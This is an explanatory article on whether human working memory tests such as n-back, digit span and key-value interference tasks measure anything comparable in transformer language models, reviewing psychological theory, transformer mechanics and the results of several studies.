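# Working memory tests and language models: do measures of human memory capacity transfer to transformers?

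## What working memory is in people, and what might correspond to it in a transformer

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind and use it in a current task. A person adding 47 and 38 without paper uses it to remember the 15 from adding the units while adding the tens. People differ in how much they can hold, and *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) notes that these differences correlate closely with differences in reasoning, learning and understanding language.

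Psychologists have standard tests for working memory. In n-back, a person watches a stream of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In digit span, a person repeats longer and longer lists of digits until they make a mistake. Since 2023, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, with conflicting results. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) reported a limit of about three on n-back, similar to the human limit. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026), all nine models repeated lists of twenty digits without a mistake, while the human participants averaged 6.88 digits.

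Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network with no obvious counterpart to a small mental store. Whether human working memory tests measure anything in these models depends on what limits working memory in people and where a transformer could have a similar limit.

### Storage and use in people

By the early 1970s, many psychologists assumed that the short-term store, which lets a person repeat a phone number, was also used for reasoning and comprehension. Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, pointed out that hardly anyone had tested this assumption. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington had also studied a patient who could repeat only two digits. If reasoning and comprehension depended on the short-term store, he should have been severely impaired, yet he showed no general impairment of learning, memory or comprehension.

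Baddeley and Hitch imitated the patient's condition in healthy students by filling up their short-term memory. In one experiment, twelve students judged whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" were true of a pair of letters such as AB. They took 2.79 seconds per problem with no other task, 3.13 seconds while repeating the word "the" aloud, 3.22 while repeatedly counting to six, and 4.27 while repeating six random digits that changed with each problem. The slowdown was greater for harder sentences. The error rate rose from 8.1% to 10.3% when students repeated the digits, but it is less telling because it rose just as much when they only said "the". In an earlier experiment, holding one or two letters in memory had not affected speed.

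So remembering digits and reasoning compete for something, but people can still do most of the reasoning when the store is nearly full. Baddeley and Hitch proposed a limited work space that people can divide between storing and processing. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reviews the model that grew out of this proposal. In that model, a speech-based store keeps its contents through silent repetition, and a "central executive" controls attention. On this account, the patient had a damaged store and an intact executive. Digit span therefore measures one part of working memory, and a person with a very long span may still be poor at doing anything with the digits.

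The best-known figure for the size of the store comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reports that people can repeat about seven items. Miller concluded that the limit applies to "chunks", units that a person has learned to treat as one thing, rather than to the amount of information. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23, while an English word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10. A limit of 23 bits would therefore allow only two or three words, but people can repeat about five. The psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits as single numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

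The number seven also appeared when people sorted tones into categories and when they judged at a glance how many dots were on a screen. Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to attribute all these limits to one process. Similarly, a chatbot and a student may both begin to fail at 3-back for different reasons.

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and collects evidence for a smaller limit of three to five chunks. Silent repetition and grouping account for much of the difference. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes work by Chen and Cowan, who prevented people from silently rehearsing. People then recalled about three chunks, regardless of the length of the list or the size of the chunks.

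### Why the limit exists

Psychologists agree much more on the size of the limit than on its cause. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2024) describes two of the competing explanations. In the slot theory, memory has about four slots, each holding one item precisely, and people guess about any item without a slot. In the resource theory, all items share one pool of resources, with no fixed number of slots. Each extra item makes memory of the others less precise, and a very imprecise memory can look just like a guess.

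Randall Engle argued that working memory capacity "is about using attention to maintain or suppress information", and that storage is secondary. The evidence comes from tasks with almost nothing to remember. In one, a cue flashes on one side of a screen just before a target appears on the other, and people with low working memory scores are slower and less accurate at looking away from the cue. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, tested Engle's view with 262 people and found almost no relation between working memory and two other tests of resisting a distracting response. Other laboratories have found moderate correlations, so Engle's view remains plausible, though perhaps in a weaker form.

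Klaus Oberauer attributes the limit on working memory to interference between bindings, the links between an item and its place or value. To remember a list, a person must know both which words were on it and where each one was, and Oberauer claims that the limit is on the second kind of knowledge. In the 2019 experiments, students saw two, four, six or eight words, each in its own frame on a screen. A second after the last word, a question mark marked one frame, and the student picked the word that had been there from a set of candidates. Students made more errors on longer lists, and in nearly all the extra errors they chose another word from the same list. They hardly ever chose a word they had not just seen, so they knew which words had been on the list but had lost track of where each one was.

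Cowan (2022) reanalysed the data in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory* and partly disagreed. One version of the experiment drew every list from the same 16 words, so students had to know whether a word belonged to the current list or the previous one. In that version, Cowan found a limit on the words themselves as well.

In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (2016), Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues reviewed three explanations of the limit: interference, shared resources, and decay, the idea that memories fade within seconds unless a person refreshes them. For verbal material, they judged decay untenable. They found the resource view tenable but strained, and interference the best fit, though it had difficulties too. Some of the interference models were Oberauer's own, which is a reason to be slightly cautious about the ranking. *Modelling Working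 Memory Capacity* (2024) instead describes a growing consensus around limited attention, while Hitch and colleagues don't take a side between slots and resources.

### How the tests work

Suppose that the letters T, K, T, R, K, R, D, D appear one at a time, and the task is 2-back.

| Position | Letter | Letter two places back | Correct answer | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | none | no match | |
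| 2 | K | none | no match | |
| 3 | T | T | match | |
| 4 | R | K | no match | R is new |
| 5 | K | T | no match | lure: K came three places back |
| 6 | R | R | match | |
| 7 | D | K | no match | D is new |
| 8 | D | R | no match | lure: D came one place back |

Position 4 is easy because noticing that R is new is enough to answer. Position 5 is a lure, meaning that its letter matches an earlier one at a nearby but wrong distance. A person has to remember where K appeared, and remembering only that it appeared doesn't help and may hurt. In Oberauer's terms, a person who answers "match" at position 5 has kept the item but lost its binding to a position. Each new letter also changes which earlier letter matters for the answer.

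Counting correct answers is a poor way to score this test. Take a person who catches the match at position 3, misses the one at position 6, falls for the lure at position 5 and gets the rest right. Over positions 3 to 8 that makes four correct answers out of six. A person who never says "match" also gets four out of six. Researchers therefore use sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", which compares two rates. The hit rate is the share of real matches that a person calls a match, here 1 in 2. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that the person calls a match, here 1 in 4. Then

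d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Since z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.25) is about −0.67, this person's d' is 0.67. The person who never says "match" has the same rate for both kinds of item, namely zero, so those answers do not separate matches from non-matches and count as chance, a d' of 0. (Because z has no finite value at exactly 0 or 1, researchers nudge such rates slightly inward before they calculate.)

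Six answers are far too few for a stable score. Gong, first author on the ChatGPT experiments, later used 1,000 sequences of 24 letters for each model at each n in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026). Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the n at which d' falls to about 1, which corresponds to, for example, 69% hits and 31% false alarms. They chose that threshold themselves, with the difficulty of the task in mind. They put the average human limit at three because human performance usually drops sharply there. However, psychologists dispute how well n-back measures working memory even in people.

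In a digit span test, the tester presents digits one by one, for example 4, 9, 1, 7, 3. The person repeats them in order in the forward version and in reverse (3, 7, 1, 9, 4) in the backward version. The lists get longer, and the score is the length of the longest list the person repeats without a mistake. Adults typically reach about seven digits forward and about five backward. The backward version is harder because the person has to rearrange the digits as well as remember them, which brings it closer to working memory in Baddeley and Hitch's sense.

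### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an n-back test, each letter is usually its own token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The pretrained models in Gong's 2026 experiments had between 6 and 48 layers. Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the letter K may encode more than the letter's identity, such as that K has appeared before and how far back.

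Information about earlier letters gets into that vector through attention heads, components that let one position draw information from earlier positions. Each layer has several. A head gives each position a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what the positions contain. The conversion, called softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose that in a 2-back test a head scores the letter two places back at 4 and its two neighbours at 2 each, and the other positions get negligible weight. The head then passes on a blend of the three letters, with 79% of the weight on the right letter and the other 21% split between its neighbours.

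After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system picks one and appends it to the text. The model then runs through its layers again for the new token, and each such run is called a pass. To avoid repeating work, the model caches the internal results, or activations, for earlier tokens, and the new token attends to them. The cached activations for the first letter of a test are unchanged at the hundredth letter.

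Layers run one after another, so a single pass allows only a limited number of consecutive steps. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call written reasoning or chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, which can start from it.

### Three places to hold something in mind

One candidate for a transformer's working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at once. During an n-back test, the window holds the instructions, the letters and the answers so far. The equivalent for a person would be doing the test with the whole list in view.

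Another candidate is the set of activations in a single forward pass. If a user asks a model to double the number of letters in the capital of France and reply with only a number, the model can work out the answer, 10, only by reaching "Paris" and then 5 within its layers, without writing either. Of the three candidates, this is the most like holding something in one's head and the hardest to observe.

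The last possible counterpart to working memory is the text a model writes for itself. It works like scratch paper, except that it becomes part of the context window and a human overseer can usually read it too.

The cached activations do not fit neatly into this division. They come from earlier passes, but later passes can read them, and they contain more information than the text does. A model could in principle work something out at token 40 and use it at token 400 without ever writing it down. Wang and colleagues group the context window and the activations together as "implicit contextual memory" and distinguish them from systems that store notes in an outside database. The window and the activations are better treated separately when the question is what a model can store without writing it down.

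If the context window is the store, forgetting becomes very odd. A person who fails at 3-back may simply no longer have the letter. A transformer still has it, a few tokens away, in a window that often runs to many thousands. Perfect recall of twenty digits is what one would expect from such a machine, since the task comes down to copying. The puzzle is why n-back should get harder for it as n grows. Gong draws the natural conclusion: since nothing has gone missing, the trouble has to lie in fetching the earlier letter or in basing the answer on it. (Text that falls outside the window really is lost to the model, but a test with a few dozen letters comes nowhere near that point.)

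Human research suggests that a limit of that kind can still be a memory limit, and that a test can measure working memory even when all the material is in view. Wilhelm and colleagues point to tasks in which people build new structures from information that stays on the screen throughout. These tasks don't require people to remember anything, yet scores on them correlate strongly with scores on ordinary working memory tests. Oberauer and colleagues likewise see reasons to think that the capacity limit applies to how much of the current surroundings a person can make available for thought at once.

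Whether the human limit has a counterpart in transformers depends largely on which explanation of it is right. If human memories decay, transformers have no equivalent, because their cached activations do not fade. Transformers also have no obvious part that comes in four slots. Shared resources look more promising, because the weights of an attention head add up to one, so one letter can gain weight only if another loses it. Interference carries over most easily, because attention heads produce blended vectors. Engle's theory is the easiest to misapply. Engle uses "attention" to mean a person's ability to stay on task despite distraction, while attention in a transformer is a weighted average, so the shared word is no evidence of a common mechanism.

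### Three views, and four meanings of "transfer"

Researchers interpret language models' scores differently. Gong and colleagues took ChatGPT's decline on n-back as a sign of a basic constraint in the model's architecture, and thought the underlying mechanism might resemble the human one in some respects. Gong's 2026 work defends a version of this view in which interference is the common factor.

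A more sceptical reading is that the scores are artefacts of the test. A model that does badly at 3-back may have misunderstood the task. Gong cites a 2025 study by Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis in which weaker models drifted into doing an easier task than the one they were set. Artefacts can also raise a model's score. A digit span of twenty may show only that transformers are good at copying, which was already known.

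Other researchers prefer to measure load in units that suit language models. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measures how many instructions a model can follow at once before it starts to drop some. It builds on earlier tests. In one, models had to write a text containing between 3 and 20 required words, and quality fell sharply as the number of required words grew. In another, the best of 20 models followed only 68% of its instructions when given 500. These tests resemble what people ask of language models, but researchers can't compare the results with human scores or draw on fifty years of debate about what those scores mean.

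Part of the disagreement comes from the question itself, because "do the human measures transfer?" can mean at least four things.

- Models might make the same pattern of errors as people. On n-back they would get worse as n rises, and their false alarms would fall mostly on lures. Behaviour alone can settle this.
- The same mechanism might produce those errors. Similar scores cannot establish that, as Miller's sevens show. It takes experiments that look inside the network and alter what they find there.
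- Scores on different tests might hang together, so that a model with a good n-back score also tends to do well on backward span and on updating tasks. In people they largely do, and Oberauer and colleagues remark that if they did not, the idea of a single working memory capacity would itself be in doubt.
- Scores might predict performance elsewhere. Human working memory scores are useful because they forecast how well a person will reason. A model's score would earn its keep in the same way if it told an overseer, before a long piece of work began, how much the model could keep straight and at what point it would have to start writing things down.

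## N-back and digit span tests given to language models

The first n-back scores from a language model were similar to human scores, but researchers who then changed the prompt or the model got very different results. On digit span tests, models far outperform people at repeating digits in order but often fail at reversing them. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how each team ran its test, so the details of the prompts matter more than they would in a study of people.

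### GPT-3.5 and the limit of three

Gong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, by sending it one letter per message. The model had to reply with "m" if the letter matched the one n places back and with a dash if it did not. Each sequence had 24 consonants, 8 of them matches, and the model completed 50 sequences at each of three levels, 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. At 1-back, its sensitivity (d') was above 1 in all 50 sequences. At 3-back, it fell to about 1, which Gong and colleagues used as the threshold for the limit of capacity.

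They also tried three changes to the prompt. One added a note to each new letter on whether the previous answer was right. Such feedback usually helps people, but with it GPT-3.5's sensitivity was no longer reliably above 1 even at 2-back. Another added three to six symbols, such as # and %, to each letter, and sensitivity was not reliably above 1 even at 1-back. The last told the model to think step by step, which left sensitivity at about 1 for 3-back. However, the required format put the answer before the explanation, so the model had to answer before writing down which letter it was comparing, and the explanation could help only with later letters.

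In a spatial version, the letter X occupied one cell of a typed three-by-three grid, and the model compared positions instead of letters. GPT-3.5 did worse on this version, with sensitivity at or below 1 by 2-back. It did better with larger grids. On a seven-by-seven grid, its sensitivity at 2-back was clearly above 1, even though the grid takes up several times as much text, so the amount of text was not the main difficulty. Gong and colleagues suggest that larger grids may cause less interference between successive positions. That makes sense, because an X returns to a recently used cell by chance less often with 49 cells than with nine.

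GPT-4 did much better, with a sensitivity above 1 in all 30 sequences at each n. Gong and colleagues tested it only up to 3-back because of the cost. Six smaller open models, including Vicuna-13B, did not reliably score above 1 even at 1-back. It is hard to attribute this to a shortage of memory, because 1-back only requires comparing the current letter with the one in the previous message, and a model that couldn't look back that far couldn't hold a conversation.

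### Misunderstanding, drift and forgetting

Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models*, gave n-back tasks to models of different sizes and found that even the larger models had serious trouble under complex conditions. Results varied with the prompting strategy, and the models relied heavily on manually corrected prompts. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, object that this experiment presented all the letters at once, which makes it a different test, and that it did not control for whether the models understood the task.

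Hu and Lewis suspected a similar problem in the GPT-3.5 result. If a person on a 2-back test kept comparing each letter with the one just before it, the tester would conclude that the person had misunderstood the instructions, not that they had reached a memory limit.

To check, they reused Gong and colleagues' sequences but changed the prompt in two ways. They added a complete worked example of 24 letters, with the correct answers, before the test. They also required the model to reply with a sentence such as "k and a are different" instead of just "m" or a dash. The sentence gives the current letter, then the letter n places back, then the verdict, so it shows which letter the model retrieved. It also makes the test easier, because both letters are side by side in the text before the model has to compare them.

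They tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. A label such as 70B in a model's name means 70 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. At 1-back, all eight models named the right letter almost every time. At 2-back, four of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, were right at most 15% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B were right a little over half the time, Qwen 2 72B 81% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B 99% of the time.

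Hu and Lewis then asked whether the failing models were following some other rule. Suppose a 2-back test presents the letters T, K, T, R, K. At the second K, the correct answer names T, a 1-back answer would name R, and a 3-back answer would name K and report a match. Hu and Lewis wrote a full set of answers under each rule, put each set after the same 2-back instructions, and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) that the model assigned to the letters in those answers. A model that has misunderstood the task should consistently assign higher probability to the letters from one wrong rule than to the correct ones, whereas a model that has understood the task but forgotten the letter should be unsure, with no wrong rule clearly favored.

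Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model, assigned the highest probability to 1-back answers under both 2-back and 3-back instructions, even after the worked example. In a separate trial with short practice sequences and a correction after each mistake, it never gave two correct answers in a row within ten attempts. Gemma 2 27B also assigned the highest probability to 1-back answers when it had only the instructions, but to answers that followed the correct rule once it had the worked example. Llama 3.1 70B assigned the highest probability to answers that followed the correct rule with the instructions alone.

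The method doesn't perfectly separate misunderstanding from forgetting. Each set of answers contains earlier answers of the same kind, so the measure partly reflects how readily a model continues a pattern, and the 1-back pattern may be the easiest to continue. A model that understood the task but was strongly biased toward recent letters might produce much the same results as one that misread the instructions. Gemma's behaviour is harder to explain that way, because the worked example changed which rule the model favoured even though it added text to process and didn't help the model retain the test letters.

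Gemma also drifted from the task during 2-back sequences. Its answers mostly followed the 2-back rule at first, but about halfway through the 24 letters, 1-back answers became more common. To test whether the model's own mistakes caused this, Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with answers that followed a rule they chose. The more 1-back answers they inserted, the more 1-back answers Gemma gave afterward. Correct answers had no comparable effect. An average score for such a model therefore combines performance on the 2-back task with performance on an easier one. Hu and Lewis give the same explanation for GPT-3.5, which had similar scores, though they traced the drift in detail only in Gemma.

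Llama 3.1 70B did well enough that the researchers could raise n to 10. They also tried graded examples, in which the model first saw a worked sequence at 1-back, then one at 2-back, and so on up to the n being tested.

| n | Right letter named | Right verdict | Right letter, after graded examples | Right verdict, after graded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 83% | 80% | 90% |
| 9 | 66% | 78% | 80% | 90% |
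| 10 | 57% | 72% | 72% | 85% |

The accuracy of the verdicts somewhat overstates the model's ability. Only 8 of the 24 letters in a sequence are matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time. The percentages also appear to include the opening letters of each sequence, which require no memory because there is nothing n places back. The 72% at 10-back is therefore unimpressive, but the 90% at 8-back and 9-back after graded examples is well above what a system with a limit of three could achieve. Performance still fell as n grew, from 99% of letters at 2-back to 57% at 10-back without graded examples. Poor comprehension can explain why weaker models failed at 2-back, but not the best model's decline.

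Llama's log-probabilities may help explain that decline. For every n up to 9, Llama assigned the highest probability to the correct rule, and lower probabilities to rules further from n in either direction. Hu and Lewis take this as a sign of real understanding, but the same pattern would also be expected if the model tracked only roughly how far back to look.

Small changes in teaching had large effects even on this model. When Hu and Lewis replaced the long worked example with short interactive practice and feedback, which is closer to how testers prepare people, the share of letters Llama named correctly at 3-back fell from 93% to 62%. When they made models write out the letters one back, two back and so on before each answer, even the weak models improved greatly. People have no time to recite the list after each letter, so Hu and Lewis consider this version a different task and report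 it only for comparison.

### N-back with the drift removed

Two years later, Gong designed a version of the test in which errors could not accumulate. The prompt begins with three solved sequences, and every earlier answer in the test sequence is correct, regardless of what the model would have answered. Gong tested 15 pretrained models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Qwen2.5-14B (2024), without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Gong compared the probabilities each model gave to "m" and to the dash, and used separate sequences to set the threshold for choosing between them, so that a general bias toward one answer would not distort the score.

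Gong also checked whether each model was following the assigned n-back rule by finding the k-back rule that best fitted its answers. The best-fitting k differed from n in only 14 of 90 cases (15 models at six values of n), all involving small models at 4-back or above. Scores still fell steeply as n rose, with a median d' of 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 4.28 at 1-back to 1.15 at 6-back. Chat versions of the smaller Qwen2.5 models, which received one letter per message as GPT-3.5 had, showed the same decline.

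This is good evidence that drift alone doesn't explain the effect of n. It is weaker evidence for a capacity of three, because by the same threshold as before, capacity was three for the largest GPT-2 model but about six for Qwen2.5-14B.

The check, however, considers only rules of the form "exactly k back", so it can miss looser rules. At 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of the lures that were one place off, against 4% of other non-matches. A model that answered "match" whenever a letter had appeared in the last few places would behave in nearly the same way, and the 2-back rule would probably still fit its answers best, since real matches outnumber lures in these sequences. The models could be doing this easier task, or the errors could come from interference, which is how many psychologists explain the same errors in people. The answers alone don't decide between the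 two. Gong's main argument for interference is that the models' activations register where the repeated letter was even when the answer doesn't reflect it.

### Digit span

Digit span needs less explaining than n-back, and models seldom misinterpret its instructions. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the test to six open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Because a model's score can change with the wording and layout of a prompt, they averaged the results over 30 variants of each prompt.

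In the forward version, every model repeated lists of 50 digits with 99% or 100% accuracy, and the researchers found no upper limit. The backward version was another matter. At 15 digits the models' accuracy was as follows:

| Model | 15-digit lists reversed correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59% |
| Qwen2 72B | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% |

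An earlier preprint from the same group, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), put the backward span of most of these models at 11 to 20 digits. The published accuracies are more useful than that range. The lists had 7, 15, 20, 30 or 50 digits, so a span of 11 can only be an estimate between 7 and 15. A model that correctly reverses 18% of 15-digit lists also does not have a span of 15 in the sense used for people.

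People lose about 30% of their span when they have to reverse the digits, while the models lost well over half. In 2026, *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reported the same pattern in 15 frontier models, which were nearly perfect at forward recall but dropped sharply at backward recall. The paper raises the possibility that items interfere with one another when a system has to manipulate them, even if it stores them perfectly. Training may also account for part of the gap, because ordinary text often repeats passages in the same order but rarely in reverse.

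Written reasoning did not reliably close the gap. De Langis and colleagues compared models trained to reason in writing with ordinary models from the same families. Reasoning sometimes helped the weaker models reverse digits, but accuracy stayed well short of perfect. Many of the failures occurred because models repeated nearly identical reasoning steps without settling on an answer.

The six models also took two harder span tests. In operation span, a person checks whether an equation is true, gets a digit to remember, and after several rounds lists all the digits. Reading span works the same way with sentences and words. The models scored between 92% and 99% on operation span and between 66% and 98% on reading span, while typical human scores are roughly 53% and 48%. These tests are hard for people largely because the equations and sentences interrupt silent repetition. A transformer doesn't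 need to rehearse the items because they are in its context window, so the interruption affects it far less.

On n-back, by contrast, the same models were no better than people. They scored 67% to 85% at 3-back, against roughly 75% for people. If one letter in three was a match, as in Gong and colleagues' sequences, a model could score 67% by never reporting a match. The six models repeated 50 digits almost without error but could not reliably compare a letter with the one three places earlier. Because the same models produced both results in a single study, it is hard to attribute the whole disagreement to the choice of models.

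### Frontier models beside fifty people

Wang and colleagues published the broadest comparison in May 2026. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people recruited online and ran nine models 50 times on each task. Besides digit span and n-back, the tasks included recalling stories, learning maps and keeping track of who had moved to which city. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

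Besides repeating lists of 20 digits in order, the longest in the test, eight of the nine models could reverse 19 or 20 digits on average. Llama 3 8B averaged about 9, and humans averaged 5.9. These results seem to contradict the collapse on backward span, but lists longer than 20 digits might have exposed a collapse. Newer models may also be better at reversal. Qwen2 7B failed on every 15-digit list in de Langis and colleagues' test, while the later Qwen3-8B reached 20 in this test with its reasoning switched off. The prompts also differed. Wang and colleagues' example of a reversed list gave each digit as a separate key press, which may have made the digits easier to keep apart.

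Some models did poorly on Wang and colleagues' n-back tests, although the researchers describe the models as near-perfect on all ten tasks. Averaged over 1-back to 3-back, people were right 86.6% of the time. Qwen3-8B was right more than 99% of the time with or without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 97.6% and GPT-5.4 93.1%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.5%, and one version of Qwen3-30B, without reasoning, scored 0%.

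A score of zero can't come from forgetting, because a model that had forgotten every letter and guessed would still get many answers right. The experiment's other conditions support this. Llama 3.3 70B's score nearly doubled, to 61.8%, when the prompt told it to simulate a human participant, and rose to 69.6% when the prompt added that people have limited memory and make mistakes. Telling the model about people's limited memory is very unlikely to have improved its own. More likely, the new wording got it to do the task, or to answer in a form the researchers could score.

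#### A memory with four entries

The study aimed to make models worse at remembering. Developers use language models to simulate students and other users, and a simulated student who remembers every word of a lesson gives a false idea of how well the lesson works. Telling the models to behave like a forgetful person changed little. On digit span tests, most models still repeated 20 digits or nearly that many.

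Wang and colleagues therefore gave the models a memory module that holds four entries, following Cowan's estimate of human capacity. The model reads the material and writes short notes, each under a label it chooses, and it can overwrite or delete them. When all four entries are full, it must delete one before adding a note under a new label. It then answers the questions using its notes, without access to the original material.

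With the module, Llama 3.3 70B had a forward digit span of 7 and Qwen3-8B had a span of 7 or 8, close to the human average of 6.88. GPT-5.4 still repeated 19 digits and Claude Opus 4.6 all 20. To fit that many digits into four entries, they must have grouped them into chunks of about five, much as Miller described people doing, although the prompt recommended one to three digits per entry.

The module also raised the two very low n-back scores, to 87.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and 84.8% for Qwen3-30B. Since the module takes memory away, a shortage of memory cannot have caused the original low scores.

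Even where the module gave models a human-like span, their errors differed from people's. When people got a list wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models that had only the reminder about limited memory. These models typically reproduced the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, while models with the module tended to give the beginning of the list and omit the rest. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time in people, 56% in models with only the reminder, and 94% in models with the module.

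GPT-5.4 could also imitate human digit spans after reading five people's results on the test. Reading results from a word recognition test did not have the same effect, although both tests draw on working memory in people. The model learned how people perform on one test, but this did not carry over to the other.

### Why the results clash

The main experiments differ in almost everything that could affect a score.

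| Study | Test | Does the model name the earlier letter? | Earlier answers in view | Written reasoning | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | n-back, n from 1 to 3 | no | the model's own | none, or after the answer | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and older open models | GPT-3.5 at a d' of about 1 at 3-back |
| Hu and Lewis | n-back, n from 1 to 10 | yes | the model's own, after a worked example | only the sentence that names the letters | GPT-3.5 and open models of 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B right 85% to 90% of the time at 8- to 10-back, after graded examples |
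| Gong | n-back, n from 1 to 6 | no | always correct | none | pretrained models of 2019 to 2024, up to 14B | median d' of 0.91 at 4-back |
| de Langis and colleagues | digit span, up to 50 digits | does not apply | does not apply | none in the main test | open models of 2024 | near-perfect at 50 digits forward, 0% to 83% at 15 backward |
| Wang and colleagues | n-back, n from 1 to 3; digit span, up to 20 digits | no | the model's own | in some models | nine models of 2024 to 2026 | GPT-5.4 right 93% of the time on n-back, and 20 digits in both directions |

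No two of these studies differ in only one condition, so comparing their scores can't show how much each condition matters. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Model generation clearly matters, since GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 with an identical prompt. So does what the model writes before answering, since weak models improved a lot when they recited the recent letters. Showing the model correct earlier answers prevents drift, but performance still falls as n increases. Written reasoning has the least consistent effect. Qwen3-8B hardly needed it for n-back, and de Langis and colleagues found that it sometimes hurt performance.

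The kind of task matters at least as much as any of these. A model can repeat a list in order by always taking the digit that follows the one it has just copied. This doesn't work in n-back, because the relevant letter changes at every step and the model has to find it by distance, though other letters may be identical to the current one. The same model could therefore repeat fifty digits forward and have trouble at 3-back. These results would conflict only if both tests measured the size of one store.

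A high score is easier to interpret than a low one because it sets a minimum for what the model can do. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back, which it could not have done without some way to locate a letter by its distance. But the score does not show that the model held the letter in mind. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) argues that n-back leaves all the letters in the context, where a model can easily find the answer.

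A low n-back score doesn't prove that a model has reached a memory limit. The model may instead have misread the instructions, drifted to another task or answered in the wrong format. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by checking which rule the answers fit, whether errors increase with n, and whether false alarms occur mostly on lures. The 15 models Gong tested mostly pass these checks, but none has more than 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only up to 3-back and reported only an average over the three levels. Both models scored higher than people on that average, but the scores don't show where either model's limit is.

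## Experiments that overload recall with competing information

A model can fail an n-back test because it misread the instructions, or pass a digit span test by copying. Some researchers have therefore used a test with simpler instructions, in which the same item is given a series of values and the model must report the last one. The earlier values make this hard. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier information disrupts recall of later information, and retroactive interference when the reverse happens. People with a high working memory capacity tend to resist proactive interference well, so *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposed resistance to interference as a measure of working memory in language models.

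### Many old values and one current value

In Wang and Sun's test, a model reads a stream of key-value pairs. The keys are categories, such as "tools", and the values are words that belong to those categories. A small version has three keys with four values each, in mixed order. It starts with "visual art: Braque", "tools: hook remover", "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: moraine".

| Key | Values in order of appearance | Correct answer |
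|---|---|---|
| visual art | Braque, Pollock, Basquiat, seascape | seascape |
| tools | hook remover, plunger, ruler, hammer | hammer |
| landform | moraine, plain, valley, dune | dune |

The model must then give the current value of each key. The correct answers are near the end of the list, in the 9th, 11th and 12th of the twelve pairs. If the model answers "Basquiat" for visual art, it has given an outdated value for the right key. If it answers "hammer", it has given a value that belongs to another key, and if it answers "Picasso", it has given one that was never in the list.

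The full test had 46 keys, and Wang and Sun varied the number of values per key from 3 to 400. The score was the share of keys for which the model gave the last value, so at 400 values per key, only 46 of the 18,400 pairs in the stream mattered.

Accuracy fell in every model, roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. On Chupei Wang's demonstration site, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 100% at 2 updates per key, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. From 12 to 400 updates, it lost about 11 points per doubling. The largest models still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates, while all but one of the models in the next size group fell to zero.

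At low loads, the wrong answers were mostly values that came shortly before the last one. As the load grew, wrong answers also came from further back in the stream, and eventually they were concentrated among the earliest values. The models also began to give words that had never appeared, which is harder to explain by competition from old values.

### Separating competition from text length

More updates also make the text longer, so length alone might explain the decline. To check, Wang and Sun gave all 46 keys a fixed number of values, either 125 or 350, and varied only how many keys the model had to report on. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked about two keys and less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46.

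The model reliably picked the last of at least 125 values per key when it had two keys to report, but failed when it had to do this for 46 keys in one answer. Neither the text length, which was the same in both cases, nor the number of old values per key can explain this difference. The control therefore rules out length as the only problem without establishing that old values are the problem.

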